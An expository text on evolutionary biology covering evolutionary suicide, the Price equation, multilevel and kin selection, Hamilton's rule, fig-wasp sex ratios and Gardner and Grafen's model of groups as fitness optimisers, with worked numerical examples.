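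If carriers have as many offspring as other males, the mutant Y leaves twice as many copies as a normal Y, so the ratio of carriers to other males doubles each generation. Suppose one male in 1,000 is a carrier and each female can raise four young to adulthood. After ten generations, half of the males are carriers, and a female has on average only one daughter who survives to adulthood. From then on the number of females falls. A population with 1,000 females at that point has about six after five more generations, and soon afterwards it has none. The shortage of females reduces the expected number of offspring equally for carriers and other males, so the mutant Y keeps its twofold advantage until the population is extinct.

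The geneticist Terrence Lyttle tested this idea in 1977 with the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. He used flies whose Y chromosome had become attached to a piece of another chromosome carrying Segregation Distorter, a gene complex that gets into more than half of a male's offspring. Like Hamilton's mutant Y, the combination caused males that carried it to have only sons. Lyttle put these males into cages with normal flies. The carriers increased much as a simple model of selection predicted, with a fitness generally two to four times that of normal males. The cage populations usually died out within about seven generations because there were too few females.

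In these experiments, selection caused extinction. Lyttle supplied the unusual chromosome, but it then spread through its own advantage, and its spread eliminated the females. It was less successful against flies from wild populations, some of which already carried genes that suppress Segregation Distorter. A later paper, *Experimental Population Genetics of Meiotic Drive Systems. III* (Lyttle, 1981), reports that laboratory populations normally accumulate such suppressors gradually, which brings the sex ratio back towards one to one. It also describes another means of escape, in which flies with abnormal numbers of sex chromosomes counteracted the distortion.

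Genes on other chromosomes can spread by suppressing the mutant Y, because a male who has daughters when almost everyone else has sons will have many grandchildren. A population's survival depends on whether such genes are present and spread before the females run out.

### Cheating bacteria

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* cooperates when it starves. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes how tens of thousands of cells gather into a fruiting body, where a small minority become spores and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants, called cheaters, produce few spores on their own but proportionally more than the normal strain in mixed groups. Selection can therefore favour cheaters in every mixed group, although each increase in their numbers leaves fewer normal cells to exploit.

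Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed cheaters with the normal strain. Over several cycles, they starved the bacteria to make them form spores, then let the spores germinate. Some cheaters persisted, while others became so common that they caused their own extinction. Rankin and colleagues recount that cheaters in these experiments could also destroy the cooperation on which the bacteria depended and drive the entire population extinct.

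Like the fruit flies, these bacteria show that selection can cause collapse. The experimenters provided the cheaters and the cycles of starvation, but the cheaters increased through their own success. The outcomes varied, so a cheater's advantage does not by itself predict extinction. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes laboratory experiments in which prolonged exploitation by cheaters led to a cooperative strain that could suppress them, apparently by producing a substance that inhibits their growth.

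### Too many male lizards

Le Galliard, Fitze and colleagues (2005), in *Sex ratio bias, male aggression, and population collapse in lizards*, studied the common lizard, whose males bite females during mating. They stocked 12 enclosures, each ten metres square, with about 73 lizards each, including 18 adults. Six enclosures had 14 adult males and four adult females, and the other six had the reverse. Nets kept out birds, and lizards that left an enclosure went to another with the same treatment.

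After a year, the average population had fallen from 73 to 35 in enclosures with more males and risen from 73 to 118 in those with more females. The difference arose partly because fewer yearling and adult females survived in the enclosures with more males, and the survivors had about two fewer offspring each. These females had an average of 3.6 mating scars, compared with 1.5 in the other enclosures, and wounds covered about three times as much of their backs. The additional deaths came in the months after hibernation, which include the mating season, and females grew equally well under both treatments. Le Galliard and colleagues therefore attributed the decline more to male aggression than to competition for food.

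The harm also reinforced itself, because female deaths raised the share of males in the male-biased populations from 56.5 to 81 per cent. In a computer model based on the lizards' survival and breeding rates, the risk of extinction grew about ten times faster with male aggression included than in a model that ignored males.

However, the experiment does not show selection driving a population extinct. The researchers set the sex ratio themselves, did not follow the spread of a more aggressive type of male, and ended the experiment with lizards still in the enclosures. The extinctions occurred in the computer model. Le Galliard and colleagues think male aggression probably evolved because it benefits males in the short term. That is plausible, but they measured only how much the behaviour harms a population when males are common.

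### Why such collapses are rarely seen in nature

Ecologists rarely see selection destroy a population, which is an obvious objection to the claim that it does so readily. Rankin and colleagues list studies that describe a tragedy of the commons in organisms ranging from malaria parasites to sea slugs. In most cases, the tragedy either reduces fitness without causing a collapse or does not occur because something prevents it. The list includes collapse only for cheating microbes and, as a theoretical prediction, for fish whose females prefer large males that are less fertile.

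Rankin and colleagues reply that collapses tend to be hard to observe. A group that is ruining itself does not last long, so biologists have little time to study it, and the groups they do find are those that avoided collapse. *Evolutionary suicide* (2005), a review of the models, adds that most species that ever lived are extinct. Biologists often attribute these extinctions to a failure to adapt to environmental changes, but adaptation itself may have caused some of them.

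This reply explains why evidence would be scarce even if collapses were common, but it does not show that they are common. Biologists can rarely tell from a fossil whether a species died out because the climate changed or because its members had evolved to take too much food. To establish evolutionary suicide, a biologist would need to observe a harmful trait spreading because it benefits the individuals that carry it, and then show that the population would have survived without the trait. *Sex Ratio Bias Triggers Demographic Suicide in a Dense Tortoise Population* comes closer than most field studies. It describes a wild population that a skewed sex ratio and forced mating are driving towards extinction, apparently the first documented case of its kind. But as with the lizards, the study does not establish that selection created the conditions that made forced mating so destructive.

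Many tragedies probably stop short of collapse, partly because taking more often brings diminishing returns. An animal with an enormous territory cannot use all the food in it, because it can only travel so fast. A trait that harms the group may also harm its bearer. Policansky (1974), in *Sex ratio, meiotic drive, and group selection in Drosophila pseudoobscura*, studied wild fruit flies in which some males carry an X chromosome that gives them almost only daughters. These males produce about half as much sperm as other males and fertilise about half as many eggs, which offsets the chromosome's advantage.

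The decline can also weaken selection for harmful behaviour. As conflict reduces a population, its members meet fewer rivals, so investing in competition may benefit them less. *Resolving the tragedy of the commons* (Rankin 2007) models this feedback between conflict and population density. Some bacteria already adjust their behaviour in this way, making less bacteriocin when few others are nearby. The feedback does not help in the consumer model, where harvesting more remains an advantage however few consumers are left, or with a driving Y chromosome, which keeps its advantage as females disappear. Le Galliard and colleagues suggest that selection may also be too weak in a rapidly shrinking population for female lizards to evolve a defence in time.

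A harmful trait may also cause a species to lose out to competitors and go extinct before the trait is severe enough to cause extinction by itself. Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues argue in *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion* that species weakened by internal conflict are outcompeted by species whose members are less selfish. They quote the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's remark that "it does not pay a species to be too well adapted", since a species that becomes too efficient may destroy its food and starve. On this account, selection among species removes some of the worst cases only after selection among individuals has produced them.

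## Measuring selection within groups and between groups

When a population consists of groups, altruists may leave fewer offspring than other members of their group, while groups with many altruists grow faster than the rest. To find out which effect is larger, biologists need to measure both on the same scale. George Price, who reinterpreted Fisher's theorem, also devised the equation that most of them use for this.

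### The Price equation

Give each individual a score *p* for the trait of interest, such as 1 for an altruist and 0 for a free-rider. The average score *P* is then the share of altruists. Let *w* be an individual's fitness and *W* the average fitness. In the form that van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, uses, the Price equation is

*W*Δ*P* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w*Δ*p*),

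where Δ*P* is the change in the average score from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *p*), is positive if individuals with high scores tend to have high fitness and negative if they tend to have low fitness. The last term covers differences between parents and their offspring, such as those due to mutation. If offspring copy their parents exactly, this term is zero, and the trait spreads whenever it goes with higher fitness.

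The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any two generations and no observation could refute it. Once the fitnesses are known, it shows where a change came from, but it does not predict the fitnesses.

If the population consists of groups of equal size, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(*w*, *p*) = Cov(group's average *w*, group's average *p*) + average of Cov(*w*, *p*) within groups.

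The first part, between-group selection, is positive if groups with more altruists leave more offspring per member. The second part, within-group selection, is negative if altruists leave fewer offspring than free-riders in the same group. In *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner (2015) formally defines group selection as the first part.

### Two groups of animals

In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 100 animals, with 80 altruists in one and 20 in the other. A free-rider has a fitness of 1 + 5*x*, where *x* is the share of altruists in its group. An altruist's fitness is 0.5 lower than that of a free-rider in the same group, so altruists have the same disadvantage in both groups. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) describes a real case in which bacteria that make a substance useful to the whole group bear the same metabolic burden whatever the group's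 make-up.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists before | 80% | 20% |
| Altruist's fitness | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Free-rider's fitness | 5 | 2 |
| Average fitness | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Altruists after | 78.3% | 15.8% |

In the first group, the altruists leave 360 offspring and the free-riders 100. In the second, the altruists leave 30 and the free-riders 160. The share of altruists has fallen in both groups, but altruists make up 390 of the 650 offspring, so their overall share has risen from 50 to 60 per cent. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the group with most of the altruists produced 460 of the 650 offspring.

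The Price equation shows how much each process contributed. The population's average fitness is 3.25. The two groups' averages lie 1.35 above and below this, and their shares of altruists lie 0.3 above and below the overall share, so the covariance between groups is 1.35 × 0.3 = 0.405. Within each group, the covariance is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08. Dividing both by 3.25 gives +0.125 for between-group selection and −0.025 for within-group selection, which add up to the rise of 0.1 in the overall share of altruists.

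The gain does not last if the groups stay separate. The overall share of altruists goes from 50 per cent to 60, 68, 71 and 71 over the first four generations, then drops to 69 in the fifth. By the fourth generation, the second group makes up less than 2 per cent of the population, so there is almost no variation between groups for selection to act on. Altruists in the first group have by then fallen from 80 to 72 per cent, and their share keeps falling until free-riders have taken over.

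*Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) describes models in which the members of all groups periodically mix and form new groups. This can prevent this takeover, but only if the new groups again differ in their share of altruists. If the 650 offspring formed groups that each had exactly 60 per cent altruists, between-group selection would be zero and altruism would decline in every group.

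### How different the groups must be

The Price equation also shows how much groups must differ for altruism to spread. Let *b* be the benefit of living in a group made up entirely of altruists and *c* the cost of being one, so that *w* = 1 + *bx* − *cp*. Then

Cov(*w*, *p*) = *b*Cov(*x*, *p*) − *c*Var(*p*).

Cov(*x*, *p*) equals the variance of *x* among groups, because *x* is the same for every member of a group. Let *F* be this variance as a fraction of the total variance in *p*. The equation becomes

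Cov(*w*, *p*) = Var(*p*)(*bF* − *c*),

so altruism spreads when *bF* > *c*. *F* is 1 if every group contains only one type and 0 if all groups have the same mixture. In the example, the variance among groups is 0.3² = 0.09 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which makes *F* 0.36. Since 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 is more than 0.5, altruism spreads. It would decline if *F* were below 0.1.

This condition is closely related to Hamilton's rule, the central result of kin selection theory, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Under this rule, a social behaviour spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the individual that performs it, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* is their relatedness. Van Veelen writes relatedness as Cov(*p*, *q*)/Var(*p*), where *q* is the partner's score. Relatedness is zero if partners meet at random and one if they are always of the same type. For full siblings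 it is normally one half, so a gene that makes an animal give up one offspring spreads if its full siblings gain more than two.

The two conditions treat the altruist's share of its own contribution differently. In a group of *n*, each altruist adds *b*/*n* to the fitness of every member, including itself. In Hamilton's rule, the cost is the altruist's loss minus its own share, *c* − *b*/*n*, and the benefit is what the others receive, *b*(*n* − 1)/*n*. *F* includes the altruist among the recipients, so *F* = 1/*n* + *r*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Substituting this into *bF* > *c* gives Hamilton's rule.

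If groups form at random in a very large population, *r* is zero and *F* = 1/*n*. Altruism then spreads only if *b*/*n* > *c*, so the altruist's own share of the benefit must exceed what it gives up. This is why contributors to the shared pot spread only when the multiplier exceeds the group size. Randomly formed groups differ slightly by chance, and those with more contributors do better, but this advantage is never enough to make altruism spread when altruists give up more than they get back. In the example with groups of 100, an altruist would give up 0.5 and get back 0.05.

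Kinship does not guarantee relatedness in this sense for a particular gene, and such relatedness can arise without kinship. Kramer and Meunier give the example of paired animals, each with a basic fitness of 3. An altruist raises its partner's fitness by 4 and lowers its own by 1. Two altruists therefore have a fitness of 6 each and two non-altruists have 3 each, but in a mixed pair the altruist has 2 and its partner 7. The altruist in a mixed pair is worse off even if the two animals are alike in most of their other genes. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that the most general form of Hamilton's rule also covers "greenbeard" genes, which cause their carriers to recognise and help one another whether or not they are kin.

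### Haystacks and splitting groups

How much groups differ depends on who founds them, how long they last and how many individuals move between them. John Maynard Smith explored this in 1964 with an imaginary population of mice that live in haystacks. A single fertilised female starts the colony in each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave and mate at random, and the females start new colonies. Some mice are timid and others aggressive. Colonies of timid mice send out more emigrants, but aggressive mice completely replace timid ones wherever both are present.

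A simplified version without sex shows how hard this makes it for timidity to spread. Suppose two random founders start each colony, and all-timid colonies send out *R* times as many mice as the others. Timid mice then become more common only if they already make up more than 1/(*R* − 1) of the population. Even if *R* is 5, timidity disappears unless at least a quarter of the mice are timid to begin with. A rare timid mutant almost always shares its haystack with an aggressive founder, and its descendants die out before the colony disperses.

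Maynard Smith took his model as reason to doubt the importance of group selection, but that conclusion depends largely on the assumption that timid mice vanish from every mixed colony. In the two-group example, altruists decline slowly enough within groups that they are more common overall after several generations than they were at the start. If the groups dispersed at that point, altruists would have increased their share of the total population.

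*Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (2016) credits Maynard Smith with the requirement that groups be able to reproduce, by splitting or sending out founders, and that they also go extinct. Traulsen and Nowak (2006) built a model with both features in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*. In each step, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring joins the same group. When a group reaches its maximum size, either it splits in two and a random group dies out, or it loses a random member. Free-riders reproduce faster than altruists in the same group, but groups of altruists grow faster and so split more often.

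If selection is weak and splitting is rare, a single altruist has a better chance of taking over the population than a mutant with no effect on fitness when

*b*/*c* > 1 + *N*/*M* + *λ*/*q*.

Here *b* is the total benefit to the other members, *N* the maximum group size, *M* the number of groups, *λ* the probability that an offspring migrates and *q* the probability that a full group splits. With 50 groups of up to ten members, the benefit has to be only 1.2 times the cost if there is no migration, but 2.2 times the cost if migration is as likely as splitting. Having many small groups with little migration between them therefore favours altruism.

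The model also makes things easier for altruists by assuming that every group competes equally with all the others. *The cancellation effect at the group level* notes this assumption in this and the other existing models of group selection. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) explain in *Group selection and kin selection* that if individuals stay near their birthplace and compete there, an altruist's help produces extra young that compete with the altruist's own relatives. In some models with non-overlapping generations, this competition cancels the benefit completely.

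Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2013), in *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, quote a review's claim that group selection can prevail only if two populations exchange less than one successful migrant in a population's lifetime. They attribute this pessimism to a focus on games in which each contribution always brings the same benefit. Altruism can spread in such games only if relatedness exceeds the ratio of the contributor's loss to the benefit, and relatedness within groups is often low.

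Schonmann and colleagues studied a game with many rounds, in which altruists contribute in the first round and continue only if enough of their group contributed in the previous one. In most groups, a rare altruist stops after one round and loses little. In the few groups that happen to contain many altruists, cooperation continues, perhaps for hundreds of rounds, and brings a large gain. Altruism can then spread when it starts out rare, even with about ten migrants per group in each generation and even though free-riders do better than altruists within every group.

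### How many sons a wasp should have

The proportion of sons that wasps produce allows a numerical test of the effect of mixing. In many species of fig wasp, females lay their eggs inside a fig, and their offspring mate there before the daughters leave to lay eggs in other figs. Since one male can fertilise many females, the most fertilised daughters leave a fig when its wasps include just enough males to fertilise all the females.

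Suppose that two mothers lay 20 eggs each in the same fig. If each has one son and 19 daughters, 38 fertilised females leave. If one mother has five sons and 15 daughters instead, only 34 females leave, but her sons fertilise five-sixths of them, or about 28. In the simplest genetic case, a mother passes on as many genes through a female that her son fertilises as through a daughter, so the two can be added together. Her total rises from 19 + 19 = 38 to about 15 + 28 = 43, while the other mother's falls to about 25. If both mothers have five sons, only 30 females leave and each mother's total is 30, but neither can gain by changing her number of sons.

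Hamilton solved the general problem in 1967 and called it local mate competition. *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* gives his result that, if *n* mothers share a patch, the evolutionarily stable proportion of sons is (*n* − 1)/2*n*. With one mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means as few sons as are needed. This is also best for the group, because a lone mother has no rivals. As more mothers share each patch, patches become more alike and competition within them matters more. The proportion of sons therefore rises towards one half, and fewer females leave to found new broods.

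*Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* reports typical figures for fig wasps:

| Mothers in the fig | Predicted sons | Typical observed sons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | as few as needed | about 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 40% |
| Many | close to 50% | levels off around 50% |

The match is good, though it perhaps makes the formula look slightly more accurate than it is. Male wasps develop from unfertilised eggs, and *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* explains that in such species inbreeding makes mothers more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons. Hamilton's later formula for this case predicts about 21 per cent sons with two mothers and 35 per cent with four, so the wasps have slightly more sons than predicted. The figures also do not show that a wasp counts its rivals, because females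 lay most of their male eggs first and lay fewer eggs when others are present, which by itself raises the proportion of sons.

*Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* describes evidence from organisms as different as fig wasps and malaria parasites that mothers adjust the sex ratio to the expected competition among their sons. In some species, however, broods remain overwhelmingly female even when many mothers share a patch. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect better than it predicts each species' sex ratio.

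### Contextual analysis

The Price equation shows how differences in fitness are distributed, but not what causes them. In Sober and Wilson's example of fast and slow herds of zebras, the equation attributes the whole change to between-group selection, although a zebra's escape depends only on its own speed.

Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth introduced a method called contextual analysis to deal with such cases. It estimates how fitness depends on an individual's own trait and on the average trait of its group, using the regression

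*w* = *α* + *β*₁*p* + *β*₂*x* + error.

The coefficient *β*₁ is the effect of an individual's own trait when the group's average is held constant, and *β*₂ is the effect of the group's average when the individual's own trait is held constant. The change due to selection then becomes

*W*Δ*P* = *β*₁Var(*p*) + *β*₂Var(*x*).

For the zebras, *β*₂ is zero, so there is no group selection under contextual analysis. For the two groups of altruists and free-riders, *β*₁ is −0.5 and *β*₂ is 5. The individual's own trait contributes −0.038 and the group's average contributes +0.138. These add up to the same total of 0.1 as the Price split, but both are larger in magnitude than its parts, −0.025 and +0.125. The condition *bF* > *c* means that the positive part outweighs the negative one.

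Contextual analysis also gives odd results when groups cannot differ in output. Gardner (2017), in *Group Selection*, imagines groups that stay at a fixed size whatever their members are like. An animal with a defective liver does better when the others in its group also have defective livers than when they are healthy. Because average liver health in the group affects the animal's fitness, contextual analysis detects group selection for defective livers, although they do not benefit the group. The Price equation detects no between-group selection, because all groups have the same fitness.

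Gardner regards the methods as complementary, since it is sometimes useful to know where differences in fitness lie and sometimes what causes them. Contextual analysis is better for testing whether living in a certain kind of group helps or harms an individual, provided that groups differ in how many offspring they produce.

In *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, Eldakar and Gallup (2011) studied water striders, insects that live on the surface of streams. Males jump on females and try to mate by force. Eldakar and Gallup scored the aggression of 30 males, then divided them among six pools, each with five males and five females. Three pools received mostly mild males, and the other three received more aggressive ones.

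Over three weeks, the pools with mild males produced about three times as many young as the other pools, by an estimate that combined egg-laying, hatching and nymph survival. About 80 per cent of the eggs in these pools hatched, compared with 57 per cent in the others. To estimate each male's fitness, Eldakar and Gallup multiplied his pool's output by his share of its matings.

A male's own aggression increased his fitness, with a coefficient of 0.393, while the average aggression in his pool reduced it, with a coefficient of −0.485. Both coefficients are in standard deviations, so they can be compared. Aggressive males mated more than their rivals in the same pool, but their pools had fewer matings in total. Across all six pools, moderately aggressive males had the highest fitness.

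Eldakar and Gallup treat the 30 males as separate observations, but there were only six pool averages, so the second coefficient is less certain than its statistical significance suggests. They also created the differences between pools themselves. They cite their earlier experiments as evidence that such differences arise without intervention, because females that can move freely leave areas with aggressive males and gather around milder ones. The study measures selection on aggression in a single set of adults, so it does not show how aggression would evolve over many generations.

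### Are kin selection and multilevel selection the same theory?

Kin selection theory divides the effect of a behaviour into its effect on the individual's own reproduction and its effect on relatives. Multilevel selection theory divides it into effects within groups and effects between groups. According to Kramer and Meunier, most biologists think the two theories are equivalent, because both divide the same total in the Price equation. In the altruism example, algebra turns one theory's condition into the other's. *Price's equation made clear* therefore describes the decades of debate as "largely over nothing".

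Traulsen and Nowak, by contrast, presented group selection as a distinct process and doubted that kin selection methods could produce their results. Lehmann and colleagues then derived the same threshold from kin selection theory. Groups in the model rarely split or exchange migrants, so each group becomes uniform before groups compete, and relatedness within groups is then one. Their derivation shows that the model needs no separate mechanism, but it does not make the original group-based description wrong.

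The most public dispute was about eusocial insects, such as ants, whose workers give up their own reproduction to help others reproduce. Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued in *Nature* in 2010 that ordinary models of natural selection explain this better than inclusive fitness does. Inclusive fitness, the measure used in kin selection, is an individual's own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives, weighted by relatedness. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, recalls that Wilson had once been a leading supporter of Hamilton's explanation. The 2010 paper drew many critical replies, including one that 137 biologists signed.

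The two sides later turned out to agree more on the biology than their tone suggested. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution*, defended the 2010 paper and accused its critics of misrepresenting it. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, replied that, on Nowak and Allen's account, the paper had meant that other factors determine which species become eusocial if relatedness is high and constant, not that relatedness is unimportant. Queller and colleagues considered this obvious from Hamilton's rule, since differences between species with the same *r* must come from *b* and *c*. They concluded that the 2010 model neither refuted kin selection nor added any insight.

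Hamilton's rule is harder to interpret when the effects of behaviour are not additive. Suppose that animals meet in pairs and catch prey only if both hunt. Hunting lowers an animal's fitness by 1, and a catch raises each hunter's fitness by 3. If *r* is the relatedness between partners and *P* is the share of hunters in a very large population, the chance that a hunter's partner also hunts is *r* + (1 − *r*)*P*, so hunting spreads when 3[*r* + (1 − *r*)*P*] > 1. When *r* is one quarter, hunting spreads only if more than a ninth of the animals already hunt.

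Biologists can still apply the general form of Hamilton's rule, in which costs and benefits come from fitting a linear regression to the animals' fitnesses. The rule will correctly indicate whether hunting is spreading. But the fitted cost changes with the number of hunters, even though the real cost of hunting is always 1. van Veelen (2018) likewise explains in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* that the rule cannot fail if costs and benefits come from a regression, but can fail if they mean how fitness would change if an individual behaved differently.

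In his 2025 paper, van Veelen shows that many rules are as general as Hamilton's. Even a rule that ignores social partners gets the direction of selection right if one refits it to each generation. He concludes that generality is a poor reason to prefer one rule, and that a rule is informative only if it reflects how the behaviour affects fitness. His version adds terms where needed, such as a separate benefit for hunting together. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* welcomes this realism but notes that, like the regression version of Hamilton's rule, the method does not predict the outcome of selection, which has to be specified in advance.

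Van Veelen's argument weakens the claim that the general form of Hamilton's rule explains every case, but it does not show that multilevel selection is a different process. Kramer and Meunier observe that critics have often compared a narrow version of kin selection with a broad version of multilevel selection. Defenders of the general form value it as a common language for comparing very different models. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reject recent proposals to replace inclusive fitness in textbooks and attribute its supposed failures to misunderstanding.

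Kramer and Meunier report Burton Simon and colleagues' argument that kin selection models cannot track the long-term effects of groups splitting, merging and dying out at different times. The usual Price equation covers one short interval and measures a group's success by its members' offspring, so using it to prove equivalence may not settle what happens over longer periods. In the two-group example, the gain of 0.1 in the first generation does not show that altruism will be in decline by the fifth.

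Kramer and Meunier suggest choosing whichever description better matches the causes. When animals briefly meet a relative and help it, there may be no meaningful group, and kin selection is the more natural description. For a gene like the *t* variant in mice, which spreads within its carriers but harms them, selection at two levels is more natural. Biologists who agree on all the calculations can still disagree about whether the result is a group adaptation, because they define that term differently.

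## When selection makes a group behave like an optimiser

Biologists often predict what an animal will do by treating it as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Gardner points out that this shortcut depends on knowing what the animal's traits are for, because otherwise nobody could say which possible trait was best. The shortcut would be useful for groups too. If a beehive behaved as though it were trying to produce as many bees as possible, a biologist could predict its behaviour without considering what each bee stood to gain. This method gives wrong answers for most groups, but Gardner and Grafen (2009) worked out the conditions under which it is accurate in *Capturing the superorganism*.

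### The group as an agent

Gardner and Grafen borrowed the idea of an optimisation program from economics. It consists of an agent's strategy *s*, the set *S* of all strategies available to the agent, and an objective function *F*(*s*), which measures how well each strategy achieves the agent's goal. A strategy *s*\* is optimal if *F*(*s*\*) ≥ *F*(*s*) for every *s* in *S*. The program defines a problem but does not imply that the agent solves it, just as a chess player can try to win and still lose.

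In their version, the agent is a group, and its strategy is its phenotype, the group's observable traits, such as the depth of its burrow. The strategy set contains every phenotype the group could have. The objective is group fitness, the average expected number of surviving offspring per member. They chose this objective because most writers on superorganisms (groups with adaptations of their own) assume it, but the method would work with others.

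To make the program more than an analogy, Gardner and Grafen connected it to evolution through a genetic model of many groups of equal size. The genotypes of a group's members determine the group's phenotype, which determines its fitness. Groups affect one another only by competing for a fixed total number of places in the next generation. The model leaves out mutation and other processes that tend to erode adaptation, which makes conditions as favourable as possible for group adaptation.

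### Six correspondences

Gardner and Grafen then looked for exact links between optimisation and changes in gene frequency. They tested six statements in three situations: clonal groups, whose members are genetically identical; groups in which competition is repressed, whose members may differ genetically but have equal expected fitness; and the general case, in which members can differ both genetically and in expected fitness.

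| Statement | Clonal groups | Competition repressed | General case |
|---|---|---|---|
| If every group is optimal, selection changes no gene's frequency. | holds | holds | fails |
| If every group is optimal, no new mutant can spread. | holds | holds | fails |
| If all groups fall equally short of the optimum, selection changes no gene's frequency. | holds | holds | fails |
| If all groups fall equally short of the optimum, at least one possible mutant can spread. | holds | fails | fails |
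| If groups differ in fitness, selection changes gene frequencies, and each gene's change equals its covariance with relative group fitness. | holds | holds | fails |
| If selection is changing no gene's frequency and no mutant can spread, every group is optimal. | holds | fails | fails |

All six statements hold for clonal groups, so a biologist can treat such a group exactly as if it were a single organism. Clones have no genetic differences for within-group selection to act on. Repression also rules out within-group selection, because it removes the differences in fitness between members. A group with sterile workers can still count as repressed if all its members had the same expected number of offspring before some became workers.

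In both situations, only the between-group part of the Price equation remains. If all groups have the same fitness, that part is zero and no gene changes in frequency. If the groups are all optimal, a mutant cannot spread because its group can do no better than the others.

The altruists and free-riders from the earlier example show what goes wrong in the general case. A free-rider has a fitness of 1 + 5*x*, where *x* is the share of altruists in its group, and an altruist has 0.5 less. Group fitness is highest, at 5.5, when all members are altruists. But a free-rider that appears among 99 altruists has a fitness of 5.95, so free-riding spreads even though every group was optimal before it appeared. If every group is half altruists, all groups are equally fit, yet altruists decline. If half the groups have 55 per cent altruists and the rest have 45 per cent, the fitter groups contain more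 altruists. The overall share of altruists still falls from 50 to about 46.5 per cent, although someone who compared only the groups would expect it to rise.

### A better trait that cannot get started

Repression of competition stops members from gaining at one another's expense, but it does not ensure that the best group trait will evolve, because that trait may need a combination of genotypes that never arises.

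Suppose groups of four animals form at random and the members of each group always have equal expected fitness. A group with no diggers has a fitness of 1. Four diggers can complete a burrow that raises their group's fitness to 2. One, two or three diggers provide no benefit, and each lowers the group's fitness by 0.1. When digging is rare, a digger is almost always the only one in its group, which therefore has a fitness of 0.9, and digging disappears. Digging spreads only if more than about 41 per cent of the animals already dig. The population can therefore remain at a fitness of 1 indefinitely, although every group could have a fitness of 2.

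If the groups were clonal, a founder with the digging mutation would produce a group of four diggers. That group would have a fitness of 2, and digging would spread at once.

In their appendix, Gardner and Grafen call the fourth statement in the table "not proven" under repression, which is weaker than calling it false. The proof of the sixth relies on the fourth, so the sixth is not proven either. The digging example shows that both can be false. But Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, doubt that this distinguishes repressed groups from individual organisms. A better body may also require several mutations at once, and Grafen's earlier proof for individual organisms assumed that mutation could supply any phenotype. Under the same assumption, both statements would hold for groups. Okasha and Paternotte accept that the assumption may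 be less plausible for groups. In the digging example, it would require four animals in one group to acquire the mutation together.

### A fundamental theorem for groups

In 2015 Gardner expressed the central result as a single theorem, modelled on Fisher's. It states that when selection within groups is absent, and only then, the change that selection makes to average group fitness equals the genetic variance in that fitness.

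The proof treats group fitness itself as the trait that is evolving. Let *w*ⱼ be the fitness of group *j* relative to the population average. Divide it into a heritable part *g*ⱼ, which is the part that the members' genes predict, and a remainder *e*ⱼ:

*w*ⱼ = *g*ⱼ + *e*ⱼ.

Each individual also has a score *g* for its own genes' contribution, and *g*ⱼ is the group's average score. An individual can have a score even for a trait that only groups show. Gardner compares this to scoring bulls for milk yield, which breeders do because bulls produce no milk but pass on genes that affect their daughters' milk.

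The Price equation gives the change in the average score due to selection:

change = Cov(*w*ⱼ, *g*ⱼ) + average of Cov(*w*, *g*) within groups.

Because *g*ⱼ comes from a regression, it is uncorrelated with the remainder. Cov(*w*ⱼ, *g*ⱼ) is therefore the covariance of *g*ⱼ with itself, which is its variance, so

change = Var(*g*ⱼ) + average of Cov(*w*, *g*) within groups.

Without selection inside groups, the last term is zero. Only the variance remains, and since a variance is never negative, selection can only push average group fitness up. (Strictly, the last term could also be zero if selection within some groups happened to cancel selection within others.)

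For the two groups with 80 and 20 per cent altruists, the variance is 0.173 and the within-group term is −0.034, so selection raises average relative group fitness by 0.138. If both groups had 50 per cent altruists, the variance would be zero and selection would lower average group fitness by 0.053. Like Fisher's theorem, this one covers only selection's direct effect.

Gardner gives the Portuguese man-of-war as an example of a group that meets the theorem's condition. It resembles a jellyfish but is a colony of many small animals with almost no genetic differences between them. Most animal groups do not meet the condition.

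Group fitness may also be hard to define when members belong to different classes, such as males and females. Gardner imagines a parasitic wasp that lays one male egg and one female egg in a caterpillar. The two siblings compete for food, so they form a social group. But the son's success has to be compared with that of other males and the daughter's with that of other females, and there may be no meaningful way to combine the two into the fitness of the pair. They can be combined if, for example, the members are genetically identical or equally successful for their class. The 2009 model has no such classes, which limits what it shows about insect colonies, whose members differ in sex, age and caste.

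### Selection, adaptation and optimality

Gardner and Grafen think much of the confusion about group adaptation comes from equating it with a response to between-group selection. Such a response is a change in gene frequencies. In the example with 80 and 20 per cent altruists, between-group selection alone would have raised the overall share of altruists by 12.5 percentage points. But altruists declined within both groups, so by Gardner and Grafen's standard altruism was not a group adaptation.

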